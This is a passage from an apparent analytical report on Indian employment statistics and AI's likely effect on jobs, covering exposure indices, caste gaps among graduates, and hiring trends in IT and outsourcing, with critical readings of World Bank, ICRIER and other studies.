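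The match is striking, but it doesn't prove that the new instructions caused the whole rise. The occupations most likely to be affected gained about 9 million women, half the total increase, and some of that growth may have been real. The firewood rule affects the annual measure, which counts side activities, so it should matter less for ICPP's weekly figures. Women's participation had also already been rising for several years.

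CEDA's *Too good to be true?*, by the Ashoka University economist Ashwini Deshpande, checks the official rise in women's participation against other sources. The official weekly rate for rural women of working age rose from 23.5 per cent in 2017-18 to 42.8 per cent in 2023-24. A private household survey by the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy (CMIE) also shows more women working since 2021, and provident fund records show more women in formal jobs. Deshpande concludes that the rise is real but came mostly from unpaid and low-productivity work. Better counting of unpaid helpers probably explains much of the rise up to 2019-20, and women working on their own account explain more of the later rise.

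CEDA's earlier analysis, *Illusory or real?*, argues that rural jobs can't have suddenly become plentiful, because rural men's participation in the labour force didn't jump as women's did. That is weak evidence, since most rural men already worked and their participation had little room to rise. Rural women's earnings are a better test. They did not rise as more women started working, as they should have if employers were competing for them.

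Distress explains the rise in women's participation during the pandemic better than it explains the continued rise in 2026, when the economy was growing by nearly 8 per cent. The most likely explanation is that many women wanted or needed to earn and found little available except farm work and tiny businesses. Better counting also raised the figures in some years.

### Official and private job counts

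The highest count of Indian jobs comes from the Reserve Bank's KLEMS database, which measures productivity by industry. It put total employment at 643.3 million in 2023-24, up 46.7 million in a year, according to Bhat and Dugal in *India cenbank data shows far more jobs than private surveys*. The government has cited the database's figure of 168.3 million jobs added since 2017-18 as evidence that employment is healthy (Press Information Bureau, 2025). These figures include farming and unpaid family work.

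The PLFS counted 562 million people at work in July to September 2025, fewer than the Reserve Bank's total for an earlier year. Much of the difference comes from using the weekly measure. The annual employment rate of 57.4 per cent would give about 618 million workers in 2025, still some 25 million fewer than the Reserve Bank's total.

KLEMS multiplies the PLFS's employment rates by population estimates, so it is not an independent check on the survey. Mehrotra argues that those estimates ignore the fall in birth rates since the 2011 census and change source from one year to the next. He is right that mixing sources can make the data show jobs that don't exist. But he also says KLEMS showed 80 million new jobs between 2020-21 and 2022-23, while the survey showed 30 million. In the series that Ghosh and Roy Bardhan reproduce, KLEMS shows 31 million for those two years and reaches 78 million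 only when 2023-24 is included, and it is that year's provisional jump that is suspicious. Mehrotra seems to have compared a three-year increase in KLEMS with a two-year increase in the survey.

Ghosh and Roy Bardhan use KLEMS data to argue that jobless growth is a myth. They calculate an employment elasticity (the percentage growth in jobs for each 1% of growth in output) of 0.008 between 2011-12 and 2016-17 and 1.11 between 2017-18 and 2023-24. The first figure supports the opposing view, since it matches IHD's finding that employment barely grew for much of the 2010s. The second implies that jobs grew faster than output, so output per worker fell. Either the database overcounts jobs or India added a great many unproductive ones.

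They also argue that consumption could not have kept growing if the new work were unpaid or badly paid. But consumption can also grow when existing workers earn more, or when households borrow more and save less. When a woman starts helping unpaid on the family farm, total employment rises, but her household's spending may not change.

Private estimates of unemployment are much higher than official ones. Bhat and Dugal report that CMIE put the rate at 8 per cent in 2023-24. CMIE asks mainly about work on the day of the interview, so it misses work done earlier in the week, and it samples households differently. The Wire's *Indian Unemployment Data Inaccurate, Warn Independent Economists* reports that in a 2025 Reuters poll, 37 of 50 economists called the official rate inaccurate, and 17 gave their own estimates, which ranged from 7 to 35 per cent. Such a wide range suggests they were measuring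 different things, and the highest estimates probably include underemployment.

The government answers that formal employment is growing fast. The provident fund, a retirement scheme for employees, gained 12.9 million net subscribers in 2024-25, up from 6.1 million in 2018-19. But many of the new subscribers may already have held the same jobs. Deshpande points out that when a firm with 19 employees hires one more, it has to register all 20.

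### How AI could make an old problem worse

Three ICPP researchers argue in a newspaper article, *AI won’t create India’s jobs crisis, but it could deepen it*, that India's shortage of good jobs began before AI but could get worse because of it (Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa, 2026). They expect AI to threaten the cognitive jobs that educated young people want, at a time when medium-skill work is already scarce.

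Software and business occupations together gained 5.1 million wage jobs in ICPP's data, well over half the growth in high-skill wage work. They are also among the occupations most exposed to AI. If employment in them stopped growing, India would lose only about 0.7 million of its 9 million additional non-farm jobs a year. But those would be professional jobs, and professionals are the one broad group whose numbers and pay both grew strongly. Graduates who couldn't find professional work would compete for clerical and sales jobs, where pay is already rising slowly.

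A further decline in India's employment elasticity could also leave too few jobs for new entrants to the workforce. An elasticity of 0.20, close to the average from 1993-94 to 2011-12, is only just enough to employ them if GDP grows by 6.5 per cent a year. If AI reduced it to 0.10, India would add about 39 million jobs of all kinds over the next decade instead of 80 million. The elasticity has often changed by more than 0.10 from one survey to the next, so economists might need several years of data to tell whether AI had caused a decline.

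## How much Indian work AI can do, and who does that work

How much AI could worsen India's shortage of good jobs depends partly on how many people do work that AI can do. Economists estimate this with exposure indices, which score each occupation by how much its tasks overlap with AI's abilities. The published estimates imply that in about 4 to 7 per cent of Indian jobs, or 22 to 41 million, AI is more likely to replace the worker than to help them. These figures cover all work, farm and non-farm, paid and unpaid.

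### How economists build an exposure index

Researchers divide an occupation into tasks and judge what AI can do with each one. The index that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024 gives the share of tasks that a person could finish in half the time with a language model and suitable software. If AI could halve the time for seven of an accounts clerk's ten tasks, the clerk would score 0.7, while a cook with one such task in ten would score 0.1.

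Researchers then count the people in each occupation. In a country with 20 clerks and 80 cooks, average exposure is 0.22. If researchers count every occupation that scores above 0.5 as exposed, 20 per cent of workers are exposed. Newspapers usually quote this share, which depends heavily on the threshold.

Other indices use different evidence. Felten, Raj and Seamans had people rate how well AI matches the human abilities each occupation requires. The International Labour Organization (ILO) used Polish data on tasks, surveys of workers and expert judgement.

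None of these scores measures whether AI will replace workers or help them. The World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025) adds a second score, developed by Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF, for how much an occupation is likely to keep needing a person. Face-to-face contact, responsibility for decisions, expert knowledge and unpredictable tasks raise this score. Doctors, teachers and lawyers are highly exposed to AI but score high, so the Bank counts their jobs as complementary to it. Call-centre agents, secretaries and app programmers are also highly exposed but score low, so the Bank counts their jobs as substitutable.

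The Bank calls an occupation exposed if it ranks in the top half of all occupations for exposure to AI, and it also divides complementary from substitutable jobs at the midpoint. Half of all occupations are therefore exposed by definition, and the share of exposed jobs might not change even if AI became better at everything. This method is useful for comparing India with Brazil, but it can't measure how much of India's work AI can do.

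### American jobs and older AI

The Felten and Eloundou indices both rely on a database of American occupations, so an accountant in Kanpur gets the same score as one in Chicago, although the one in Kanpur may spend more of the day entering invoices and less analysing accounts. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used skills surveys to show that workers in developing countries do far fewer non-routine analytical tasks, even in highly exposed occupations. Generative AI mainly targets those tasks, so American scores probably overstate its reach in India. But entering invoices is also easy to automate, often with cheaper software, so the accountant in Kanpur isn't necessarily safer.

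*The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026), a study of caste and graduate work in India, matches all three indices to the 130 occupation groups in the PLFS and finds that they rank occupations similarly. The rank correlation is 0.92 between the two American indices and just over 0.8 between each of them and the ILO's. This is good evidence that the order of occupations is about right, but weaker evidence that the scores suit India, because Poland, like the United States, is a much richer country.

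The indices are also out of date. Felten and colleagues published the original version of theirs in 2021, before ChatGPT and before AI agents that carry out long projects with little supervision. The World Bank accepts that current indices probably understate both exposure and possible productivity gains. ICPP compared the two American indices with 2026 data on how people use Anthropic's models, and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.84. The occupations that researchers expected to be exposed are largely the ones in which people now use AI, at least among Anthropic's customers. However, the indices' ranking of occupations can remain accurate even if AI can now do much more in every occupation.

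### How many Indian workers are exposed

In October 2025 the World Bank estimated that 22 per cent of South Asian jobs were exposed to AI. About 15 per cent of all jobs were complementary to AI and 7 per cent were substitutable by it. India's average exposure is slightly below the region's, and its exposed jobs are more often complementary than those of any other country in the region, so its substitutable share should be a little under 7 per cent. It can't be far below that, because India has more than four-fifths of the workers in the countries the Bank includes.

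Jobs exposed to AI pay well. They account for 42 per cent of South Asian earnings, with 28 per cent going to jobs AI could complement and 14 per cent to jobs it could replace. The replaceable jobs make up 7 per cent of all jobs, so they pay about twice the average.

The Bank's later estimate is lower. Its *World Development Report 2026* puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Himal Press' *AI puts more jobs at risk in rich countries than developing ones* reports that another 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries could become meaningfully more productive. In October 2026 a World Bank Group executive director said that slightly more than 4 per cent of jobs in India were at risk,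 according to Times of Oman's *Only 4% of Indian jobs at risk from AI disruption* (2026).

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could replace up to 12 per cent of India's non-farm workers and complement 42 to 48 per cent, according to Rediff's *How Generative AI Will Reshape India's Job Market* (2026). Mishra finds that only 3.8 per cent of Indian employment falls in the two most exposed bands of the ILO's index, but that is a share of all employment, including farm work.

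The table applies these shares to the latest count of 579 million people at work, about 330 million of them outside farming.

| Estimate | What the share covers | Likelier to be replaced | Likelier to be helped | Indian workers replaceable | Indian workers helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2025 | South Asia, all work | 7% | 15% | 41 million | 87 million |
| World Bank, 2026 | Developing countries, all work | 4.5% | 16.2% | 26 million | 94 million |
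| Times of Oman | India, all work | Just over 4% | – | About 24 million | – |
| Goldman Sachs, in Rediff | India, non-farm work | Up to 12% | 42–48% | Up to 40 million | 139–158 million |
| ILO index, in Mishra | India, all work | 3.8% (two most exposed bands) | – | 22 million | – |

Goldman Sachs and the World Bank's 2025 report give similar estimates of how many workers AI could replace. Goldman's figure, 12 per cent of non-farm workers, is about 7 per cent of all workers, which is close to the Bank's. Goldman expects AI to help more people than the Bank does, 24 to 27 per cent of all workers compared with 15 per cent.

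The World Bank's two estimates differ mostly because of method. In 2025 the Bank put the share of substitutable jobs at 15 per cent in emerging markets outside South Asia. Ten months later it put the share at risk across all developing countries at 4.5 per cent. Those economies cannot have changed so much in that time. Splitting occupations at the midpoint counts many moderately exposed jobs as substitutable, while a stricter threshold counts only the most exposed ones.

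The World Bank's figure for complementary jobs may also be too high for India, where surveys record the owners of many tiny businesses as managers. The Bank gives chief executives as an example of a complementary occupation. In Mishra's data, 5.1 per cent of employed upper-caste graduates are managing directors or chief executives, so many of them probably run very small firms. AI may well help a shopkeeper, but probably not in the way it helps the head of a large company.

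The IMF's late-2026 outlook for Asia uses 40 million job adverts from 19 economies to track employers' demand for workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Business Standard's *Shifts in labour market* (2026). The adverts show more about what employers are doing than an exposure index can, but they don't show how many Indian workers are exposed.

The figures in the table are not forecasts of job losses. If AI removed a quarter of the replaceable jobs over ten years, India would lose between 5 and 10 million jobs, before counting any new ones. India needs about 80 million more jobs over that decade just to employ new entrants at today's participation rate. Those losses would make it harder to employ them all, but would not cause jobless growth by themselves.

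### Job growth in exposed occupations since 2018

ICPP has tested whether occupations exposed to AI are already shrinking. It repeated its comparison of non-farm occupations between 2018-19 and 2025, but ranked them by exposure instead of education or pay. The figures cover only wage workers.

| Occupations ranked by exposure | Change in share of people aged 15–59 | Approximate number of people |
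|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | +1.2 to +1.6 points | 10–14 million |
| 40th to 80th percentile | Little or none | – |
| Most exposed fifth | +0.6 points | 5 million |
| All non-farm wage work | +3.3 points | 29 million |

The last column shows how many more people did this work in 2025 than would have if the share of the population doing it had stayed the same. The two indices give the same figure for the most exposed fifth but different figures for the least exposed fifth. Most of the rest of the increase must have come from occupations between the 20th and 40th percentiles, which are also among the less exposed.

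The most exposed occupations, which include software developers, accounting clerks and finance professionals, added workers. ICPP concludes that exposure has not so far come with job losses. That is true of the whole period, but it is weak evidence of AI's effect, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than halfway through, and Indian firms hardly used generative AI before mid-2024. Software companies also hired heavily during the pandemic. An occupation could have grown quickly until 2022, shrunk afterwards and still show an increase over the seven years.

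Exposure also correlates with education and pay, so the pattern could have other causes. Construction labourers are among the least exposed workers in India, and their numbers rose because India was building a great deal. Moderately exposed occupations often need mid-level skills, and they were growing slowly for reasons that predate generative AI.

Total employment also responds slowly to changes in hiring. Suppose an occupation has 1 million workers, 40,000 people leave each year and employers hire 80,000. If AI leads employers to halve their hiring, the number of workers stops growing but doesn't fall. Half the young people who would have been hired miss out, but a survey of everyone at work shows no losses. A better test would compare exposed and unexposed occupations year by year before and after 2022, or look at job adverts, which have fallen for the most replaceable jobs.

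### Education, age and sex

Exposure to AI rises with education, but the risk of being replaced by it is highest for moderately educated workers, who often do office work without much authority or specialist knowledge. The World Bank finds that once it accounts for how much AI would complement each job, people with postgraduate degrees are no more exposed than those in jobs that need only a high-school education.

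After the same adjustment, exposure is highest at ages 21 to 25, because younger people are less likely to have the responsibility and expertise that make a worker hard to replace. Without the adjustment, young workers appear less exposed than older ones, because many of them do manual work. ICPP also finds slightly higher exposure among people aged 24 to 35 than among all working-age people.

Studies differ on whether men or women are more exposed to AI, in large part because they cover different workers. The World Bank finds that men are more exposed in South Asia, while ICPP finds that women are. Among graduates, Mishra finds that women are less exposed than men. The World Bank includes farming, which employs a large share of women. ICPP covers only work outside farming, where construction employs millions of men in jobs that AI can't do. Among graduates, men are more likely to work in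 software and finance, while women often teach or work in health care.

How exposed those women graduates are depends on the index. Mishra says that every index treats teaching and health care as unexposed. But the World Bank, using a version of the Felten index that Mishra also uses, counts teachers and doctors as highly exposed and complementary to AI. Mishra's comparison of men and women uses the ILO's score, so it shows that women graduates are less likely to hold jobs that AI can automate, but not that AI won't affect their work.

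The World Bank reports that 60 per cent of formal workers in South Asia are exposed to AI, compared with 17 per cent of informal workers, who usually have no written contract or social security. But informal workers make up about 90 per cent of the total, so these figures imply that roughly seven in ten exposed workers are informal. Many of them probably run shops or other small businesses and would have little to fall back on if they lost customers to AI.

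### Caste and graduate jobs

Mishra's study covers about 83,000 employed graduates in the 2025 PLFS. It compares upper-caste graduates with three groups: Scheduled Castes, whom higher castes historically treated as untouchable; Scheduled Tribes, India's officially recognised indigenous communities; and Other Backward Classes, a broad category of disadvantaged castes.

| Employed graduates, 2025 | Scheduled Tribes | Scheduled Castes | Other Backward Classes | Mostly upper castes |
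|---|---|---|---|---|
| In farm or elementary work | 32.0% | 24.6% | 19.9% | 12.1% |
| In the ILO's two most exposed bands | 12.5% | 13.6% | 15.8% | 18.9% |
| Exposure gap within the same district (standard deviations) | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.14 | – |

The last row uses the ILO index and adjusts for age, sex and whether people live in a town or a village. The other two indices give similar gaps.

A quarter of employed Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of those from Scheduled Tribes work on farms or as labourers, cleaners or in similar jobs. AI is unlikely to replace them, mainly because they never got the kind of job a degree is supposed to lead to. Differences are also large in office work, with software developers making up 5.3 per cent of upper-caste graduates and 2.1 per cent of Scheduled Caste graduates. The gap for Scheduled Castes is widest among graduates aged 15 to 30. The public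 sector reserves jobs for disadvantaged groups, and the gap there is about half as large as elsewhere.

Mishra argues that AI will widen differences in pay between castes. Salaried graduates whose jobs are one standard deviation more exposed to AI on the Felten index earn about 20 per cent more. At that rate, the exposure gap accounts for a pay gap of roughly 5 per cent for Scheduled Castes and 7 per cent for Scheduled Tribes.

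The argument depends on AI raising pay in the occupations that already pay well. That may not happen for software developers. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* lists them, along with accountants and call-centre agents, among the exposed workers whom AI is least likely to complement. If AI reduces demand for developers, the pay gap between castes could narrow because upper-caste graduates lose good jobs. Scheduled Caste graduates would gain nothing from that, and those now trying to enter software would find fewer openings.

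### Why India will not automate everything AI can do

Whether a firm uses AI also depends on what the AI costs. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the engineering institute IIT Madras, compares the price of a human call-centre agent with that of an AI voice service. Its examples are illustrative, and many of the prices come from companies that sell AI.

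| Cost of a call in India | Rupees per minute |
|---|---|
| Human agent, including office and management | 8–20 |
| Managed AI voice service | 4–9 |
| Basic AI service without support or integration | 0.4–2 |

According to the paper, a human agent costs four to five times as much as a managed AI service. The paper's figures suggest about twice as much, unless one compares the most expensive human agents with the cheapest AI. Saving half would still tempt many firms, but it leaves less money to cover mistakes, unhappy customers and the cost of passing difficult calls to a person.

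The saving may not last, either. The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2030, resolving a customer's query with generative AI will cost more than $3. That is about 255 rupees, enough to pay even an expensive Indian agent for nearly 13 minutes. Gartner expects AI companies to stop subsidising their prices, but cheaper models could easily prove the forecast wrong. The Indian company Sarvam AI already charges 82 per cent less for its model than OpenAI does for GPT-5.4 Mini.

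Language temporarily protects some workers from AI. According to practitioners whom Ravindran and colleagues cite, AI still struggles when callers switch between Hindi or Tamil and English, or raise several problems in one call. Nobody has published a rigorous test of this. If the practitioners are right, AI will replace agents in export jobs, who serve foreign customers in English, sooner than agents in domestic jobs, who serve Indian customers in several languages.

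Connecting an advanced model to a company's systems has a large fixed cost, which a bank can spread over millions of customers but a workshop with eight employees can't. India has roughly 63 million small and medium-sized businesses, employing about 110 million people, and Ravindran and colleagues expect them to rely on cheap, single-purpose tools, such as those that check parts for defects or fill in tax returns. The law also protects some jobs. For example, only a chartered accountant can certify a company's accounts, but this protects accountants more than the trainees who used to prepare those accounts.

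Because of these differences, AI could harm India before it helps. Cheap models are good enough to take over most routine calls and bookkeeping. Reading complicated scans or researching case law needs better models, specialist training and reliable equipment, so the tools that would help doctors and lawyers spread slowly outside big cities. According to Dawn, a joint study by the ILO and the World Bank found a similar problem across developing countries, where the workers AI could replace are often already online, but many of those it could help lack a reliable connection.

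### Does low exposure protect poorer workers?

Low exposure to AI protects workers such as farm labourers in Bihar from direct replacement for now, because a language model can do hardly any of their work. But the ILO warns that lower exposure does not mean lower risk, because even a little automation can seriously harm workers with weak legal protection (UN News, 2025). Farm labourers could also lose work if relatives in the city lose their salaries and send less money home.

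In the longer term, AI may threaten the jobs that poorer families hope to reach. Business Standard describes farming as partly protecting India, but less so as the country develops and people move into services and manufacturing. Jobs in the ILO's two most exposed bands make up 3.8 per cent of all Indian employment but 16.6 per cent of graduates' employment. ICPP finds the lowest exposure in states such as Bihar, Jharkhand and Uttar Pradesh, and some of the highest in Karnataka, Maharashtra and Telangana, where many graduates from poorer states look for work.

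Most people who leave farming find work on building sites, in shops or as drivers, and AI directly replaces few of those jobs. Their better-educated children are the most likely to lose out, particularly those who finish school or an ordinary degree and look for a first office job. The World Bank finds the greatest risk of replacement at that level of education.

If people stay in the 22 to 41 million replaceable jobs for about 30 years on average, retirement alone creates 0.7 to 1.4 million openings a year. High-skill wage employment outside farming has recently grown by about 1.3 million jobs a year. If employers used AI instead of hiring people to replace retirees, young Indians could lose about as many chances at an office job as that growth provides.

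## What has happened to hiring in Indian IT and outsourcing

If AI reduces hiring in India, it should do so first in IT and outsourcing. The industry's staff write code, answer customers and process documents, all of which AI does well, and many of its clients are American companies that adopted AI sooner than Indian firms did. So far the industry has kept adding staff, though more slowly, and the slowdown has mainly affected beginners. AI probably explains part of the slowdown, but job adverts weakened before many Indian firms used generative AI, so other causes matter too.

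### Revenue and staff since 2020

India's technology industry employed 5.4 million people in 2023, according to the World Bank, and 5.95 million in March 2026, according to the industry body Nasscom. If the two counts are comparable, the industry added about 550,000 jobs while generative AI was spreading. Its workforce grew by roughly 4 per cent a year between 2023 and March 2025, then by 2.3 per cent in the year to March 2026.

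Revenue per worker rose by about 3.7 per cent in that last year, before allowing for inflation.

Company accounts cover a longer period. Mishra and colleagues analysed about 750 IT firms in a database kept by the Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy. The totals they report must be averages per firm, because HCLTech alone had revenue of 356 billion rupees in one quarter of 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *HCLTech Adds 6,450 Employees In September Quarter, Headcount Hits Record 2.3 Lakh* (2026).

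| Year to March | Revenue per firm (billion rupees) | Wage bill per firm (billion rupees) | Wages as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17.2 | 6.4 | 37% |
| 2022 | 19.1 | 7.7 | 40% |
| 2023 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 45% |
| 2024 | 22.4 | 10.9 | 49% |
| 2025 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 49% |

If firms had replaced staff with AI on a large scale, wages should have fallen as a share of revenue. That share rose until 2024 and then levelled off. The wage bill still grew by 9 per cent in the last year of the series, down from 23 per cent two years earlier. Wage bills also grow when pay rises, so they are only a rough guide to employment. The series also stops in March 2025, before AI agents could do long programming tasks with little supervision.

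### The largest companies

India's five largest IT services companies are Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra. Together they added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Das (2026), in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*. The comparison makes 2026 look stronger than it was, because TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before.

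| July–September 2026 | Staff at end of quarter | Change in quarter | Staff growth in quarter | Revenue growth in quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 598,056 | +4,258 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Infosys | 332,542 | +4,480 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| HCLTech | 230,339 | +6,450 | 2.9% | 2.3% |

The revenue figures come from EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Wipro's revenue was flat and its staff numbers fell.

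At all three companies in the table, staff grew slightly faster than revenue, the opposite of jobless growth. But graduates join in batches, so a single quarter's figures can be misleading. HCLTech took on 6,136 graduates in July to September but only 1,056 in the quarter before, when its staff fell by 3,292, according to IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026). Over the full year its staff grew by 1.6 per cent. Infosys comes closest to growing without adding staff. It added 551 people in a year, or 0.2 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026).

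Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, told Das that the increase was not a sign of a revival. He expects the five companies to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people this year, which he calls the lowest in a decade. That is a small increase for companies that together employ more than a million people, but it can hardly be the lowest in a decade, because the five added about 3,000 in the first half of the previous year and Infosys then shrank by nearly 4,000 between September 2025 and June 2026.

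Recent graduate hiring has been stronger than fears about AI would suggest. TCS made 25,000 job offers to graduates for the year to March 2027 and said further hiring would depend on demand (Malik, 2026, *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*). It took on 10,000 of them in July to September (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*). Its total staff rose by only 4,258, so departures among experienced staff must have exceeded hires by about 5,700. Infosys plans to hire 20,000 graduates. Together the two companies expect to take on about 45,000 graduates this year, less than 1% of the roughly 5 million people who graduate in India annually.

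Openings also depend on how many people resign. At Infosys the annual resignation rate in IT services fell from 14.3 to 12.7 per cent in a year. In a workforce of 332,542, that means about 5,300 fewer vacancies, nearly ten times the company's net increase in jobs. Some employees probably stayed because other firms were hiring less.

### AI and job adverts before ChatGPT

*AI and Services-Led Growth* (Copestake, Marczinek, Pople and Stapleton, 2023), the first major study of AI and hiring in India, used Indian job adverts from 2010 to 2019. It covers an earlier kind of AI, mostly machine learning systems that make predictions from data. Demand for AI skills in services grew rapidly after 2016. According to the World Bank's review of the research, this growth reduced the number of adverts for other jobs and the pay they offered. The effect was strongest in skilled work that involved analysis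 and communication.

The economists used a shift-share method. They worked out how exposed each firm was to the new technology from the jobs it already had, then checked whether the more exposed firms changed their hiring more as the technology spread. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect successful firms choosing to buy AI.

The study's data end before the pandemic, so neither the hiring boom that followed nor ChatGPT can explain its findings. But it is weaker evidence about total employment, because people whom one firm did not hire may have found work at another, and the IT industry kept growing throughout the period.

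### The World Bank's study of 28 million adverts

The World Bank's economists used 28 million online job adverts published in South Asia between August 2020 and early 2025. Lightcast, a labour market research firm, collected them from job sites, and the great majority are for jobs in India. Professional and managerial jobs make up 73 per cent of the adverts, but only 8 per cent of workers in household surveys hold such jobs. The results therefore describe office jobs in cities. They may also miss many first jobs in IT, because large Indian companies recruit directly from colleges.

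The economists counted the adverts for each occupation every month, then tested whether the more exposed occupations fell behind after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their basic model is:

log(adverts) = occupation effect + month effect + β × (after November 2022) × (AI exposure)

The occupation effect accounts for permanent differences between occupations, such as employers always advertising for more software developers than proofreaders. The month effect accounts for anything that changes hiring equally in every occupation. The coefficient β measures how far an occupation fell behind after ChatGPT's release for each extra unit of exposure.

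The Bank's main finding is that monthly job adverts fell by about 20 per cent for the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and most easily replaced by it. In one of its examples, adverts for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent relative to those for machine operators.

These falls are relative, and the number of adverts was generally rising. Adverts grew by 41 per cent on average in the most exposed occupations that AI does little to complement, and by 96 per cent in the least exposed ones. If both groups had started with 100 adverts, the most exposed group would have ended with 141, which is 28 per cent fewer than the 196 in the least exposed group.

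The Bank also divided occupations into four equal groups according to how much AI complements the worker.

| Occupations, by how far AI complements workers | Estimate of β | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.15 |
| Second quarter | −0.39 | −0.60 to −0.18 |
| Third quarter | −0.22 | −0.39 to −0.06 |
| Highest quarter | −0.14 | −0.37 to +0.08 |

The Bank concludes that exposed jobs such as teaching and law escaped the fall because they still need a person. The table only partly supports this. Exposure may have had no effect in the quarter of jobs with the highest complementarity, but the uncertainty range includes an effect as large as the one in the lowest quarter. The biggest estimated fall is in the second-lowest quarter, but it would be in the lowest if the Bank's explanation were right. Complementary jobs probably did fare better, but these data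 can't firmly establish that.

Adverts for jobs that ask for up to five years' experience grew 21 per cent more slowly in occupations as exposed to AI as software development than in occupations as exposed as an electrician's. The Bank found no significant change in adverts for jobs that ask for more experience.

Among jobs that require only secondary schooling, adverts fell by 24 per cent in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Adverts that ask for a degree did not fall measurably. This fits the idea that AI threatens clerical and call-centre work first, and is mildly reassuring for graduates. However, part of the fall may come from employers adding a degree requirement to jobs they used to offer to school-leavers. In exposed occupations, the share of adverts asking for a degree rose as the share asking only for secondary schooling fell. The Bank did not publish a separate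 estimate for graduates with little experience, the group Indian families worry about most.

### Outsourcing adverts fell while exports rose

To study outsourcing, the Bank's economists used a list of 37 occupations, including software developers, accountants, secretaries and call-centre staff, which ChatGPT suggested and they revised by hand. After November 2022, adverts in these occupations fell by about 30 per cent relative to all the others (reported as 35 per cent, which is a difference in logarithms), and the pay on offer fell by 8 per cent. The list classifies jobs by occupation, not employer, so it includes an accountant at a hospital in Lucknow as well as one who keeps the books of a foreign company.

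Demand for AI skills rose at the same time. By March 2025, 12 per cent of adverts in these occupations asked for them, about twice the share before ChatGPT. The share among other adverts was 4 per cent. Across all adverts that gave a salary, jobs that needed AI skills paid about 28 per cent more than similar jobs without them.

The World Bank's February 2026 presentation shows that India's exports of computer services kept rising through mid-2025. Rising exports alongside fewer job adverts look like jobless growth in a single industry. This is the best evidence of jobless growth in India, but it is some way short of proof because employment in the industry was also rising.

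Job adverts can fall sharply even at a growing company, especially when fewer people resign. A company with 100,000 staff that loses a quarter of them each year and wants to grow by 5 per cent has to fill 30,000 jobs. If only 13 per cent leave and it wants to grow by 2 per cent, it has to fill 15,000.

### What IT firms told ICRIER

For a study by Mishra and colleagues, interviewers for ICRIER questioned 651 people at 620 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly in person. The firms included outsourcing companies, start-ups and foreign companies' Indian offices.

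| Question | Increase | No major change | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| How has AI changed your overall hiring? | 24% | 11% | 65% |
| Entry-level workforce, last 24 months | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| Mid-level workforce, last 24 months | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Total workforce, next two years | 28% | 44% | 27% |

Most respondents (82 per cent) reported no change in senior staffing. When asked which work was disappearing across the industry, they most often named data entry and clerical jobs (227 mentions), manual software testing (105) and entry-level programming (95).

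Respondents also rated 14 occupations on their exposure to AI and on changes in demand. Demand had grown most for highly exposed occupations, including software analysts, software developers and statisticians. It had fallen only for human resources and legal staff, whom respondents considered the least exposed. Mishra and colleagues conclude that AI mainly helps technical workers, and that the industry has slowed its hiring without shrinking.

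The finding about entry-level hiring is fairly convincing. It agrees with the World Bank's evidence from job adverts, and OpenAI, which supported the study, had no obvious reason to want this result. Graduate hiring at the largest companies improved several months after the survey ended, so this may be a recovery.

The evidence for growing employment is much weaker, because the survey of firms had no question on whether total staff had grown. Mishra and colleagues instead rely on the Periodic Labour Force Survey, in which employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021-22 to 5.2 million in 2023-24. These figures cover all workers in the industry, including the self-employed. A 37 per cent rise in two years seems too fast for a period when revenue growth was slowing. The data also end just as Indian firms were starting to use generative AI. Nasscom's count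 is better evidence that employment grew.

In ICRIER's survey, teams shrank modestly on average in the divisions that firms said AI had affected most. This was true of all ten types of division, including software development, where the decline was among the smallest. In 38 per cent of the affected divisions, output rose while the team shrank. Only 11 per cent had larger teams and less output.

The link between exposure and demand is also less solid than it looks, because the same people judged both. A manager who was enthusiastic about AI could easily have rated both highly. The scoring was uneven too. Respondents could say that demand had increased "a lot" (1.5 points) or "a little" (0.5), but there was only one answer for a decrease (minus 1). A firm that doubled its developers therefore moved the average more than a firm that cut nearly all of them.

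ICRIER's survey counted each respondent equally, whatever the size of their firm. Only 20 per cent of large firms had increased entry-level staff, compared with 35 to 41 per cent of smaller firms, so weighting the answers by employment would make the results for entry-level hiring look worse. About nine in ten of the people ICRIER approached did not take part, and struggling firms may well be missing.

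OpenAI's role calls for more caution about the title, *This Time Is No Different*, than about the answers. Readers can see these problems because Mishra and colleagues published their questionnaire and scoring method.

### Was it the pandemic hiring boom?

IT companies hired heavily during the pandemic as clients moved more of their business online, and many ended up with more staff than they had work for. The hiring boom ended around the time ChatGPT appeared. HCLTech's increase in staff in September 2026 was its largest in 16 quarters, so it had last hired at that pace around the second half of 2022.

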